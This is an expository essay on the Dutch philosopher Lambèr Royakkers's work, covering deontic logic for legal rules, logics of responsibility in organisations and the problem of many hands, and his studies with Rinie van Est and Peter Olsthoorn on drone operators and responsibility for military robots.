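# Lambèr Royakkers: from the logic of legal rules to the ethics of technology

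## Studies and doctoral work on the logic of legal rules, to 1998

Lambèr Royakkers is a Dutch mathematician, philosopher and lawyer, and professor of Ethics of the Digital Society at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e). He studies the ethical and legal problems that digital technology raises, often those involving robots and artificial intelligence. He began by studying how to express legal rules in formal logic, and took a doctorate on the subject at Tilburg University in 1996.

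### Education

Royakkers studied technical mathematics at Eindhoven, as well as philosophy and social sciences. He also took a postgraduate teaching qualification in mathematics there and studied law at Tilburg. One of his master's theses, dated 31 August 1992 and supervised by A. Sarlemijn and A. J. A. Storcken, is an introduction to social choice theory (*Inleiding in de maatschappelijke keuzetheorie*), the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, for instance by voting. His interest in the subject seems to have lasted, as he gave expert comment in October 2023 for a press item headed, in translation, "Fine, an electoral threshold, but one where every vote counts".

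R. P. Nederpelt Lazarom and J. J. C. Meyer supervised another master's thesis by Royakkers, *Predikatieve deontische logika*. Predicate deontic logic is a logic of obligation that can also handle statements about individuals, such as "every driver must stop". Eindhoven University of Technology's research portal dates the thesis to 30 September 2002, six years after his doctorate, but the biography on the same portal puts all his degree studies before the doctorate. Both can be right only if he finished or registered the thesis very late. A wrong year is perhaps the simpler explanation, since the thesis looks like preparation for the doctorate.

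### Deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Paul McNamara and Henry Prakken, in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the subject, date the discipline from a 1951 article by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who modelled it on the existing logic of necessity and possibility. There was one earlier attempt, by Ernst Mally in 1926.

The usual notation has three operators. Op means "it is obligatory that p", Pp "it is permitted that p" and Fp "it is forbidden that p", where p stands for any statement. One operator is enough to define the others:

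- Pp is short for not O(not p): a thing is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.
- Fp is short for O(not p): a thing is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

In the basic system, standard deontic logic (SDL), Op means that p holds in every ideal alternative to the actual world. An ideal alternative is a possible world in which everyone meets every obligation that exists in ours. Pp means that p holds in at least one ideal world, and Fp that it holds in none. Unlike necessity, obligation does not imply truth. People break rules, so the actual world may not be ideal, and p does not follow from Op.

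The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the axioms of SDL. Besides ordinary propositional logic there are two that matter here, by their customary names:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it is obligatory that p brings q with it, and p is obligatory, then so is q.
- D: Op → not O(not p). Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.

A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory. On the ideal-worlds reading, this odd-sounding rule is harmless because logical truths hold in all worlds, including the ideal ones. Axiom D corresponds to the assumption that at least one ideal world exists.

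### Two speed limits

Axiom D causes problems when one tries to formalise actual law. The introduction to *Extending Deontic Logic for the Formalisation of Legal Rules* (Royakkers, 1998), the book that grew out of the doctorate, has a section called "Conflicting speed limits". The version below is an illustration, as are the formulas in the rest of this section, which are not in Royakkers's own notation.

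Two ordinary maximum limits do not conflict in the strict sense, because a driver who keeps to the lower one obeys both. So suppose that the national road authority requires cars on a certain road to drive at least 80 km/h, and that the municipality through which the road runs forbids more than 70. Let p be "the car drives at 80 km/h or more". The national rule is Op. The municipal rule is that the car must do at most 70, and since a car doing at most 70 is not doing 80, axiom K turns this into O(not p). The rest is mechanical:

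1. Op, from the national authority.
2. O(not p), from the municipality.
3. O(p → (not p → (p and not p))). The formula inside the brackets is a logical truth, so it is obligatory.
4. O(not p → (p and not p)), from lines 1 and 3 by axiom K.
5. O(p and not p), from lines 2 and 4 by axiom K.

By line 5, the car both does and does not drive at 80 in every ideal world. No world is like that, so there are no ideal worlds, which contradicts axiom D. (There is a shorter route as well: applied to line 1, D gives the denial of line 2.)

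Dropping D doesn't solve the problem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so line 5 and axiom K imply Or (r is obligatory) for any statement r. The driver would be obliged to sound the horn, to keep silent and to drive into the canal. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and it makes a formalised statute book useless if it contains even one conflict.

A defender of SDL can reasonably say that O describes the final verdict, meaning what a person must do all things considered, and that at that level the law requires only one of the two speeds, though somebody has to work out which. But whoever formalises the law has to write down both rules before anyone has reached a verdict, and those rules conflict. In *The Logic of Reasonable Inferences*, a paper from the law faculty in Groningen, De Vey Mestdagh, Verwaard and Hoepman go further. In their view, the body of legal rules evolves out of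 conflicting opinions, so inconsistency is a meaningful part of it, and a logic for justifying legal decisions ought to incorporate that inconsistency.

### Who commands and who is bound

Lines 1 and 2 show neither the authority behind the rule nor the person who must obey it, and a lawyer would want to know both. Royakkers had worked on the second omission before finishing the doctorate, in *A deontic system with actors* (Royakkers and Dignum, 1994), written with the computer scientist Frank Dignum. They presented their system at a workshop in Amsterdam on the correctness and reusability of information systems.

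The thesis, *Representing Legal Rules in Deontic Logic*, followed in 1996, and the book in 1998. Royakkers analyses there both the actors to whom norms apply and the authorities who enact them. The result is a relativised obligation, an obligation operator marked with the person bound, the issuing authority, or both. If d is the driver, n the national authority and m the municipality, the two speed rules become:

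- O(d,n) p
- O(d,m) not p

Each authority now has its own set of ideal worlds. The car does at least 80 in all of n's ideal worlds and less than 80 in all of m's. Neither set is empty, so axiom D holds for each authority separately. The derivation above now stops at line 4, because line 5 would have to combine line 4, an obligation from n, with line 2, an obligation from m, and axiom K works only on obligations from the same authority. The conflict remains, since the two sets have no world in common.

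Marking the person bound by an obligation has a different use, which is to identify who is in breach. "It is obligatory that the car is insured" leaves this open. Adding the owner as an index settles it, and somebody else, such as a parent, can still fulfil the owner's obligation by paying the premium. The index can also be a group, which leads to the collective obligations that Royakkers studied afterwards.

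The book develops these indices twice, once within SDL and once within dynamic deontic logic, where obligations attach to actions rather than states of affairs. Much law prescribes actions ("stop at the line") and only indirectly how the world should be. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, also stress the distinction between what ought to be and what ought to be done, as a way to avoid the traditional paradoxes of deontic logic. Their interest was practical. An information system simply enforces ordinary constraints, but its designers may also want to state constraints that users should respect and can violate, such as a return date for library books. Dignum was then in the computer science department at Eindhoven.

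The technique goes back to a 1988 paper by John-Jules Meyer, whom Royakkers thanks in his preface for comments on the thesis. Write [α]V for "every way of carrying out action α ends in a violation". Then:

- α is forbidden if [α]V.
- α is obligatory if [−α]V, where −α stands for not doing α.

Let α be "drive at 80 or more". On the road with two rules, both [α]V and [−α]V hold. The formulas are consistent and correctly imply that the driver will commit a violation at any speed. But a single V does not distinguish the violations, which matters when working out who may fine whom. If V carries indices, driving fast leads to V(d,m), an offence by the driver against the municipality's rule, and driving slowly leads to V(d,n), an offence against the national one.

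The book also has a chapter, not in the thesis, on a method for checking formulas. For readers unused to axiomatic proofs, Royakkers extended the tableau method of the Dutch logician Evert Beth, originally meant for propositional logic, to deontic logic. One assumes that a formula is false and breaks it into smaller parts. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the formula is valid. For example, if Op → p is false, then Op is true and p is false in the actual world. Then p must be true in all ideal worlds, which does not contradict its being false in the actual one. The branch stays open and supplies a counterexample, a world in which a driver ignores the limit.

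### Enactment

Indices for authorities work when the clashing rules come from different authorities, but legislatures also contradict themselves. If the national authority issued the minimum speed in 1980 and in 1995 forbade speeds above 70 on the same road without repealing the earlier rule, the formulas are O(d,n) p and O(d,n) not p, which is again a contradiction.

Royakkers answered by separating the enactment of a norm, the act by which an authority issues it, from the obligation that results. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* has a related distinction. An official who tells a motorist "you may park here for one hour" can create a permission by speaking. A passer-by who uses the same words reports an existing permission, and only the report can be true or false. But an enactment is an event, so a statement that it took place is also true or false. One can therefore say without contradiction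 that an authority enacted two incompatible norms.

The logic has to reflect this, and an ordinary operator for "n has enacted that" would not. If it obeyed axiom K, two incompatible enactments would combine into the enactment of a contradiction, and the authority would have enacted everything. Royakkers and Dignum presented work on the problem in *The logic of enactment* (1997) at a conference on artificial intelligence and law in Melbourne, and Royakkers revised the corresponding chapter "rather thoroughly" for the book. The revised version draws on epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, including a device called local reasoning.

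Local reasoning is a way to describe people whose beliefs do not fit together. Somebody may believe one thing at work and the opposite at home, and draw sensible conclusions in each frame of mind without ever putting the two side by side. Applied to a legislator, it might go as follows. Give authority n several bundles of worlds, one for each occasion on which it has legislated, none of them empty. Let E(n) A, "n has enacted that A", be true if A holds throughout at least one bundle. Now:

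- In every world of the 1980 bundle Op holds, so E(n) Op is true.
- In every world of the 1995 bundle O(not p) holds, so E(n) O(not p) is true.
- In no world do Op and O(not p) hold together, because axiom D still applies inside each world. So "n has enacted that Op and O(not p)" is false.

The sketch above can record the inconsistency without letting every conclusion follow from it, but it also blocks harmless inferences. Suppose that one statute obliges drivers to stop after a collision, and another obliges them, if they stop, to leave their name. Anyone would conclude that drivers must leave their name after a collision, but this does not follow if the two statutes sit in different bundles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection against the main families of logic that tolerate conflicts. In the sketch, one can avoid the problem only by deciding which enactments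 belong in the same bundle. That comes close to deciding which of them are compatible, and the logic was supposed to help with that decision.

After enactment the book turns to the applicability of norms. A rule for lorries may be in force without touching the driver of a car. The same chapter contains another addition to the thesis, the difference between weak and strong permission. An act is weakly permitted when no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted when an authority has expressly allowed it. SDL has only the weak kind, since Pp is by definition the absence of a prohibition. For speed limits the difference is real. Where the law is silent on driving at 100, a new municipal ban simply ends the weak permission and there is no conflict. If a national statute expressly allows 100, the ban contradicts an existing norm, and a court may have to choose between them. (The driver, oddly, has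 no problem: nobody breaks a permission by driving slowly.)

### Which rule prevails

Drivers are not necessarily obliged to obey a speed limit just because a municipality enacted it. The municipality may have exceeded its powers, or a higher rule may override the limit. A principle that whatever a competent authority enacts is obligatory would have to allow exceptions, because otherwise it would again yield both Op and O(not p) when both authorities are competent.

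Defeasible reasoning is reasoning whose conclusions can be withdrawn when an exception or a stronger rule appears. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Royakkers and Dignum took up the subject while Royakkers was finishing the thesis. They presented their approach in *Defeasible reasoning with legal rules* (Royakkers and Dignum, 1996) at a workshop on deontic logic in Sesimbra, Portugal, in January 1996. The thesis also had a chapter on defeasible deontic logic, which Royakkers left out of the 1998 book because a revised version had appeared in Donald Nute's 1997 collection *Defeasible Deontic Logic*.

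Logics of this kind commonly treat norms as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this is obligatory", and add a ranking of the rules. For the road in the example there might be three:

- r1 (national): if the car is on this road, it must do at least 80.
- r2 (municipal): if the car is within the municipality, it must do at most 70.
- r3 (national): if there are roadworks, the car must do at most 50.

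The conditions of r1 and r2 both hold, and their conclusions exclude each other. If r1 ranks above r2, it defeats r2, and the driver must do at least 80. When the driver learns of roadworks, the conditions of r3 hold too. If r3 ranks above r1, the earlier conclusion no longer holds, and the driver must slow down to 50. Nobody has repealed r1, and it applies again when the roadworks are gone.

Lawyers have long used maxims to rank conflicting rules. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) lists the three in common use. *Lex superior* gives priority to the rule from the higher authority, which is why r1 beats r2. *Lex specialis* gives priority to the more specific rule, so the roadworks rule beats the general one. *Lex posterior* gives priority to the more recent rule, and would settle the case of the legislature that contradicted itself in 1995.

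The maxims can conflict. If a new municipal by-law contradicts an old national statute, date favours the by-law and rank favours the statute. Lawyers usually let rank decide there, but a conflict between a recent general statute and an older specific one is harder, and in either case the maxims themselves need a ranking. Sometimes none of them helps, as with two equally specific rules in the same statute. Most logics of this type then derive neither Op nor O(not p). If permission is merely the absence of a prohibition, the driver is then free to choose, which is an odd result from two strict rules. According to Governatori and Mullins in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, one point on which defeasible deontic logics differ is whether one may derive permissions from conflicting norms.

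Priorities and the logic of enactment serve different purposes. A judge who has to tell the driver what the law requires needs a ranking of the rules. A civil servant checking a draft statute against existing law wants to know whether the two conflict, and a method that simply applies the stronger rule could hide the conflict.

### Reception

Reviews of the 1998 book are hard to find, and later general accounts of deontic logic seem not to discuss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in November 2026, has a very long bibliography that includes Meyer's 1988 paper and Nute's collection, but nothing by Royakkers. It even lists the papers printed directly before and after the one by Royakkers and Dignum in the proceedings of the Sesimbra workshop. The omission is weak evidence about the quality of his work, because the entry's stated focus is deontic logic itself and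 not applications such as the formalisation of legal rules.

The field was also crowded, especially in the Netherlands. In 2000 Royakkers reviewed Prakken's *Logical Tools for Modelling Legal Argument*, a study of defeasible reasoning in law, for a logic journal. Besides Prakken's thesis and his own, he cited half a dozen Dutch doctoral theses on legal reasoning, argument or obligation, written between 1994 and 1998 in Amsterdam, Utrecht, Maastricht, Twente and Rotterdam.

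Researchers now use defeasible deontic logic to model legal rules and policies and to resolve conflicts between norms in multi-agent systems, where many software agents act under shared rules.

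## Responsibility in organisations and the problem of many hands, 1998 to 2015

In his 1998 book, Royakkers allowed a whole group to bear an obligation. If an editorial board owes its authors a decision by 1 June and nobody has sent one by 2 June, the logic shows that the board is in breach, but not which member should answer for it. Royakkers worked on that question until 2015, first with computer scientists and then with moral philosophers.

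By then he was back in Eindhoven. His profile on Eindhoven University of Technology's portal does not give the year he joined the staff, but he was there by 2006, when a workshop paper gave the university as his affiliation. The portal also lists a 2004 chapter among the university's output, which suggests he may have started earlier, but universities often register work that their staff did elsewhere. His first post there is also unclear. The publisher of the 2015 book by van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart describes him as associate professor in Ethics and Technology in the School of Innovation Sciences.

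### From the group's duty to the member's

In *Collective Obligation and Commitment*, presented at a conference in Florence, Dignum and Royakkers (1998) discussed commitment and the duties of groups. In a 2000 paper, they used individual and collective commitments to specify which member is responsible for which part of a group's duty. They then wrote *Collective obligations and agents: Who gets the blame?* with Davide Grossi and John-Jules Meyer (2004).

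Their answer relies on the group's plan. Most collective duties need different people to do different things, often in a fixed order, so one splits the duty into tasks and assigns each to somebody. If the group fails, one looks for the task that went wrong.

In his thesis, Royakkers had asked what a set of norms requires, and the index on an obligation recorded who had to obey it. Here the norm was clear enough (a decision by 1 June), and the task was to derive the index from facts about how the group had organised itself.

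### Power, coordination and control

*Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, a 2006 workshop paper by Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, is the fullest short account of the theory. They wrote it for designers of multi-agent systems, but nearly everything in it also applies to human organisations, and their running example is an editorial board.

The three authors distinguish at least three relations between roles, whereas an ordinary organisation chart shows only one, from boss to subordinate. They match each relation with an act. People stand in these relations only through the roles they occupy. In the table, i occupies the role on the giving end of the relation and j the role on the receiving end.

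| Relation | Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Power | i delegates a task to j | j now has an obligation to carry out the task |
| Coordination | i informs j of a fact | j knows the fact; if i has checked a fact and knows it, i must pass it on |
| Control | i monitors whether j has done a task | if the task has failed, i must do it |

There is one more rule for control: a controller who knows that j has an obligation must monitor whether j meets it.

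The relations need not coincide. A managing editor may track every reviewer's progress (coordination) without being able to order anyone to do a review (power). The editor's request then creates no obligation, even if it is firmly worded.

### The definitions

The formulas use the dynamic logic of the previous section, with the agent written in. [i:α]p means that p holds after every way in which agent i carries out action α, and Kᵢp that i knows p. D(τ) stands for what the authors call the untoward event (it has nothing to do with axiom D): the goal or task τ has become impossible, or less possible than before. With these they define:

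- **Task-based responsibility.** Agent i occupies a role, and the plan allocates τ to that role.
- **Causal responsibility.** D(τ) does not yet hold, i is about to do α, and [i:α]D(τ). In other words, i does something that is bound to bring about the untoward event. Failing to act counts as an action here.
- **Social responsibility.** Agent i is task-based responsible for τ, and D(τ) holds. This is the person who has to answer to the organisation.
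- **Causal blameworthiness.** Agent i is causally responsible and knows that α leads to the untoward event: Kᵢ[i:α]D(τ).
- **Task-based blameworthiness.** Agent i is task-based responsible for τ, knows it, and is able to achieve τ.

Property 1 is supposed to state that if i has the task τ, then i has an obligation to achieve τ and would cause the untoward event by doing otherwise. But the printed formula is [i: achieve(τ)]D(τ), which means that i would cause the event by carrying out the task. The explanation just beneath has achieve(¬τ), which must be what was meant.

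The definition of task-based blameworthiness has a similar gap, but here the explanation doesn't fill it. The formula doesn't require the task to have failed, so a reviewer who knows about a review, is able to write it and delivers it on time satisfies all three clauses. The formula presumably also needs D(τ).

### A late review

Suppose the board plans to have a paper reviewed and then notify the author, and the plan makes the chair responsible for getting the review done. The chair has power over the members and delegates the review to one of them. A week later there is no review.

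1. The plan allocates the review to the chair's role, so the chair is task-based responsible for it.
2. Because of the power relation, the delegation creates an obligation for the member to write the review.
3. The member lets the week pass, which is bound to make a timely decision impossible or less likely. The member is causally responsible.
4. The untoward event now holds, and the plan still allocates the review to the chair. The chair is socially responsible.

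Step 4 depends on Royakkers and colleagues' principle that "task-based responsibility cannot be delegated." Delegation gives the member a new obligation but does not change the plan. So if authors complain to the board, the chair will answer them and can then complain to the member.

Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question that depends on what they knew. The member is blameworthy if they knew of the deadline and knew that missing it would hold up the decision. In the version the authors discuss, the chair forgets to tell the member that the review is due within a week, so the member causes the delay but is not to blame for it.

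The chair had a responsibility to inform the member if there is a coordination link, the member cannot do the job without the information, and the chair could have checked it. The formulas tie this responsibility to tasks that the plan itself gives the recipient, so strictly it fits a member whom the plan names as reviewer better than one who got the job by delegation. The chair also knew whose task the review was, and is blameworthy for the delay if able to write the review. This ability clause fails if the paper is in a field the chair cannot judge. If the chair also honestly forgot to inform the member, there may be nobody to blame, although the chair still has to answer for the delay.

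The definition of causal responsibility fits this version of the story badly, because it applies only if the untoward event does not hold before the agent acts. If the chair's silence had already made a timely review less likely, then D(τ) held before the member did anything, and under the formula only the chair caused it. The authors clearly want to say that the member caused it.

In a longer treatment published in 2007, the three added a condition for causal responsibility, that the outcome was not already bound to happen without the action. Under the 2006 formula, if the journal's office is about to burn down whatever anyone does, a member who makes coffee is causally responsible for the missed deadline, because the deadline is missed after every way of making coffee. They also let a delegate acquire task-based responsibility, but reserved accountability for people who had the task under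 the original plan. A member acting as a delegate therefore still does not become accountable in the chair's place.

### What the model leaves out

The authors write that a person is blameworthy if they knew "or could have known" what would happen, but the formulas include only actual knowledge. A member who never opens e-mail from the board therefore cannot be blameworthy under them. This is a serious gap in a theory of responsibility, because much real blame is for negligence.

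The account also leaves out intention, so it does not distinguish a member who holds back a review to delay a rival's paper from one who knowingly lets the review run late. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) adds intentions to agency, knowledge and obligation, and so separates causal, informational and motivational responsibility.

Maksim Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) object to accounts in which no one is responsible until the bad event happens, and they build a probabilistic logic of responsibility for taking risks. The objection only partly applies to the 2006 paper, which already counts a reduced chance of success as an untoward event. But the paper cannot express how large the reduction is, so it does not distinguish a slight delay from one that leaves no hope of success.

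The theory also assumes that a plan already exists. Somebody has to draw up the plan, allocate the tasks and decide what to do if it fails, and somebody has to coordinate that work too. Royakkers and colleagues point out that this leads to an infinite regress, and they stop after one layer. But if the board never gave the review to anyone, no one is task-based responsible for it, and the fault lies in the layer they left out.

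The last difficulty, which leads to the second half of this work, arises when several people fail to act. Suppose the board needs only one review and asks two members, but neither delivers. In the 2007 semantics, an agent's action leaves open what other people do at the same time. The second member might still have delivered despite the first member's omission, so that omission did not guarantee the failure. The same holds for the second member's omission. The definition therefore makes neither member causally responsible, even though the two omissions together guaranteed the failure.

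### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. Because many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, it is hard to find anyone who is morally responsible for the result. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* names Thompson as one of the first to raise the problem, and mentions financial crises, global warming and bankruptcies as later examples.

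Royakkers took up the problem with Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology in Delft, and other philosophers. Their article, published online in 2011 and in print in 2012, uses climate change to work out what the problem is. Billions of people contribute to warming, but most add very little and would change almost nothing by stopping alone, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome.

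They define the problem of many hands as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that one may consider morally problematic. Some gaps are justified. If a bridge collapses for a reason that no engineer could have foreseen, nobody is blameworthy, and blaming someone would be unjust. They argue that whether a gap is a problem depends on why one distributes responsibility, which depends partly on whether one is looking backward, at who deserves blame for a harm, or forward, at who ought to prevent one. For example, it may be tolerable that nobody is to blame for past emissions, but if nobody has a duty to cut future emissions, the harm continues.

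A critic writing in E-International Relations objects to the article's remark that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change", arguing that it leads to paralysis and that research should not treat the matter as one of individual responsibility. The first point seems unfair to the authors, who qualified the remark with "in some sense" and called the gap morally problematic, which implies that someone should fill it. The second point has had more support. Piazza (2021), in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change*, starts from the same many-hands analysis, alongside the economists' tragedy of the commons, and puts collective responsibility at the centre.

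### The 2015 book

The project's main result was a book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). Van de Poel wrote the two chapters that set out the theory. Royakkers wrote the introduction with him and the third chapter with the logician Tiago de Lima. De Lima, Royakkers and Dignum had published *A Logic For Reasoning About Responsibility* in 2010, which logicians were still citing in 2024.

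The definition is stricter than in 2011. A problem of many hands exists if one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible. This gives a clearer test for a gap in responsibility, since one can compare the collective with its members. It also requires a collective that can bear responsibility, which is easier to accept for a company than for everybody who drives a car. The authors therefore recognise "occasional collections" as well as organised groups and people acting jointly. The members of an occasional collection have no common aim, but one could reasonably expect them to organise themselves to prevent harm.

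Van de Poel explained the conditions for responsibility to Quartz, in *When a company does something wrong, how should we decide who to blame?*, after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came out and its chief executive resigned while denying wrongdoing. There are five:

- knowledge of what could go wrong;
- a causal contribution;
- freedom to act;
- wrongdoing;
- capacity, which small children, for example, lack.

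Each condition can be read more or less strictly. The knowledge condition may require that people knew, or only that they could have known. Causing a harm may or may not include failing to prevent it.

The argument that a group can be responsible even if none of its members is responsible depends largely on the knowledge condition. For example, one engineer may know that a valve sticks in frost, while another knows that the customer will use it in Norway. Neither can foresee the accident, but anyone with both pieces of information could. The group therefore meets the knowledge condition, although neither engineer does.

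This also makes a formal treatment possible. If "the group is responsible" meant "some member is responsible", the definition of many hands would be a contradiction. A logic of many hands therefore needs notions of group knowledge and group action that do not reduce to those of individual members. De Lima and Royakkers formalise the concepts of the first two chapters, and in 2020 Royakkers and a co-author published a further logic of the same ideas, with group knowledge, ability and knowing how. They use it to detect cases of many hands and to prove how accountability, blameworthiness and obligation are related.

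The 2006 paper supplies a reply to the valve example. If the first engineer had a coordination link to the second, perhaps one of them ought to have spoken up and can be held responsible as an individual. If there was no link, one may doubt whether the pair "knew" anything, and look instead for whoever designed the organisation without one. Van de Poel drew a similar practical lesson, that companies have reason to set up clearer lines of power and communication.

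### Objections and rival accounts

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought the book useful to people who distribute responsibility in technical institutions, but had doubts about its philosophy. Van de Poel distinguishes five senses of responsibility: virtue and obligation, which are forward-looking, and accountability, blameworthiness and liability, which are backward-looking. He says that a consequentialist, for whom only results count, may assign obligations to whoever is best placed to act, or may adopt a non-consequentialist principle instead. The reviewer answers that a consequentialist can adopt such a principle only as a rule of thumb. The reviewer adds that the person best placed to do one good thing need not always do it, since that person might do more good elsewhere. Both objections seem right, though they weaken the book's account of moral theory more than its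 definition of the problem.

Neelke Doorn's chapter proposes that the people involved agree on a fair procedure for dividing responsibilities. Following John Rawls, Doorn hopes that people with different moral theories can still agree on particular judgements. The reviewer makes the more practical objection that they may not, especially if they disagree about what fairness is. The reviewer also advises readers who aren't interested in deontic logic to skip the formal chapter, and says they will still be able to follow the rest.

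Braham and van Hees instead distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where at least some of those responsible are responsible for different features of it. They say both are roughly facets of Thompson's problem. The 2015 definition covers only voids, but many of the cases that trouble people seem to involve fragmented responsibility. At a company that cheats, for example, one person may have written the software, another set an impossible target and a third ignored the cheating. Van de Poel told Quartz that no individual is responsible "for all of climate change", which is compatible with everyone being responsible for a little of it.

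The number of voids also depends on how much one demands of individuals. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* (2023) compares seven simple criteria in one formal language. Under one criterion, people can be responsible for an outcome only if they causally contributed to it. Another requires only that they did not promote the opposite outcome. The two members who each failed to send the one review that the board needed did nothing, in the ordinary sense, to promote a timely decision, so they meet the second criterion whether or not they meet the first. The void that the 2006 definitions produced may therefore result from how they define cause.

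In 2010 Rosja Mastop analysed the problem in a logic of agency with intentions, treating it as a faulty inference from everyone acting responsibly to the group obeying a given norm. The inference fails because people may be unable to do their part, may not know what it is, or may fail by accident. Adding assumptions and distributing tasks can narrow the gap between individual responsibility and group compliance, but Mastop concluded that it never closes completely. This limits the hope, in the 2006 paper, of guidelines for designing organisations in which certain responsibilities are "covered at all times", since a board can assign every review to someone and a review may still not be done.

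## Military ethics and the robot studies with Rinie van Est, 2007 to 2017

In September 2007, while still working on the logic of responsibility, Royakkers took a second post, as associate professor of military ethics at the Netherlands Defence Academy in Breda. Eindhoven University of Technology dates the end of this appointment to 2012 in the text of his profile, but to 1 April 2014 in its list of his external positions. According to the publisher of his later book *Just Ordinary Robots*, he led a research programme on the "moral fitness" of military personnel from 2009 to 2014. That fits the later date slightly better, though he could have led the programme from Eindhoven.

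Royakkers wrote his main studies of robots in these years with Rinie van Est of the Rathenau Institute in The Hague. The institute does technology assessment, which is research, often for a parliament, on a technology's social effects and the policy choices it raises. It wrote *Working on the robot society*, a report on robots and employment, at the request of the Dutch House of Representatives. Van Est has a background in applied physics and political science and also lectured at Eindhoven.

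### The drone operator

By 2010 crews at a base in Nevada were flying armed Predator drones over Afghanistan. Many lawyers and ethicists thought that responsibility was clear as long as a human being approved every shot. Royakkers and van Est (2010), in *The cubicle warrior*, doubted this. They relied on two of the conditions for responsibility that van de Poel later listed, freedom and knowledge, and argued that the operator may not meet the second:

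1. The operator is safe, far away, and sees the enemy only through an interface much like that of a computer game.
2. This makes it easier to regard the people on the screen as less than human.
3. Dehumanising people is one route to what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which someone acts without the guilt that would normally hold them back.
4. A disengaged operator is not fully aware of what firing a missile does.
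5. The operator therefore does not decide knowingly, and one cannot reasonably hold them responsible.

Royakkers and van Est expected three developments to make matters worse by turning the operator from someone who controls the machine into someone who watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. People who feel they have little control are more inclined to go along with harmful decisions.

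The first development was a response to stress among operators, who may watch a massacre they cannot prevent. One described shooting at targets for twelve hours, driving home, and talking to the children about homework within twenty minutes. More abstract images would probably spare operators some of this stress, but would also hide that the targets are people, and in the extreme case operators might believe they were playing a game.

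Another development was software that gives moral advice. The roboticist Ronald Arkin was working on an "ethical governor" to suppress unlawful attacks, with funding from the US Army. An operator may leave the judgement to such a system and feel that the machine made the decision.

The last was speed. Military systems combine information from many sources into one clean picture, and the operator has to act on it at once, without knowing what the system has left out or how reliable the rest is. In *A Literature Review on New Robotics*, Royakkers and van Est (2015) later cited a former drone operator who had told The Intercept that US forces often ordered strikes on the location of a suspect's mobile phone without confirming on the ground who was carrying it, so an operator who followed every instruction could kill somebody who had borrowed the phone.

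The evidence for disengagement was thin. The psychological studies in the 2010 article mostly concern attitudes, such as support for attacks on Iraq and Yugoslavia. For drone operators themselves, the article relies largely on remarks that the writer Peter Singer had collected, including a young pilot's comparison of the work to a video game. The reports of stress point the other way, since people who come home distressed have presumably understood what they did. Rauch and Ansari later studied diaries that US Air Force drone personnel had kept, and found that the technology created a "distanciated intimacy". There were 43 diarists, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021), which describes their work as "infused" with moral emotions. (People who keep diaries may of course be more reflective than their colleagues.)

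A drone operator far from a target also doesn't always know less about it than a pilot overhead. The 2015 review describes how NATO pilots over Kosovo stayed above 15,000 feet for their own safety and bombed a convoy of refugees that they mistook for Serbian tanks. A drone with good cameras could have flown lower, and its operator might have seen that they were refugees.

The last step of the argument has a further problem. Royakkers and van Est first say that the knowledge condition covers what people should know, but then excuse operators because of what they actually fail to realise. One can surely expect a pilot to know that missiles kill people, however much the screen looks like a game. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus similarly objected in 2016 that an operator who lacks moral awareness must still take adequate steps to find out the relevant facts, and is negligent otherwise. In *Lethal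 Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) report the objection without really answering it, but their conclusion that operators have only "partly" lost control of their decisions is milder than that of 2010.

The argument works better in the mobile phone case, because the operator could not have found out who was carrying the phone. It suggests that responsibility lies with whoever designed or approved the procedure. As a remedy, Royakkers and van Est want screens designed to convey the moral reality of an attack while damping the strong emotions that lead to war crimes. They admit that this is hard, and the two aims do seem to conflict.

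### Who answers for the robot

Peter Olsthoorn was a colleague of Royakkers at the Defence Academy. In *Military Robots and the Question of Responsibility*, Olsthoorn and Royakkers (2014) examined the whole chain of people behind a robot, from the designer to the commander and the operator. They left out robots that learn, but added them in the 2018 chapter. A learning robot can change its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so what it will do is often impossible to predict.

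They hold that responsibility normally lies with the commander, and that robots do not change this. Even if a robot selects its own targets, someone has planned the operation, set the limits and decided to send it. Commanders must take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent war crimes. A commander who uses a robot where that is illegal is at fault, much like one who orders an illegal bombing.

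The philosopher Robert Sparrow had objected in 2007 that this does not work for robots with enough autonomy. He argued that it is unfair to blame commanders for decisions they did not control. It is also unfair to blame the programmers, because the robot's autonomy has cut the connection between their work and its acts. In Sparrow's view, a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for civilian deaths, so armies must not use such weapons if nobody can.

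Royakkers and Olsthoorn give two replies, both from other philosophers. The first is that Sparrow treats a robot's autonomy as if it were a human being's. Noorman and Johnson, in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, had criticised treating robot autonomy as a black box. A learning robot may find new solutions, but only within a range set by its designers, which they can base on the laws of war. The second reply, from Champagne and Tonkens, is that a sufficiently senior officer can accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. If no officer will do so, the army should not deploy the robot.

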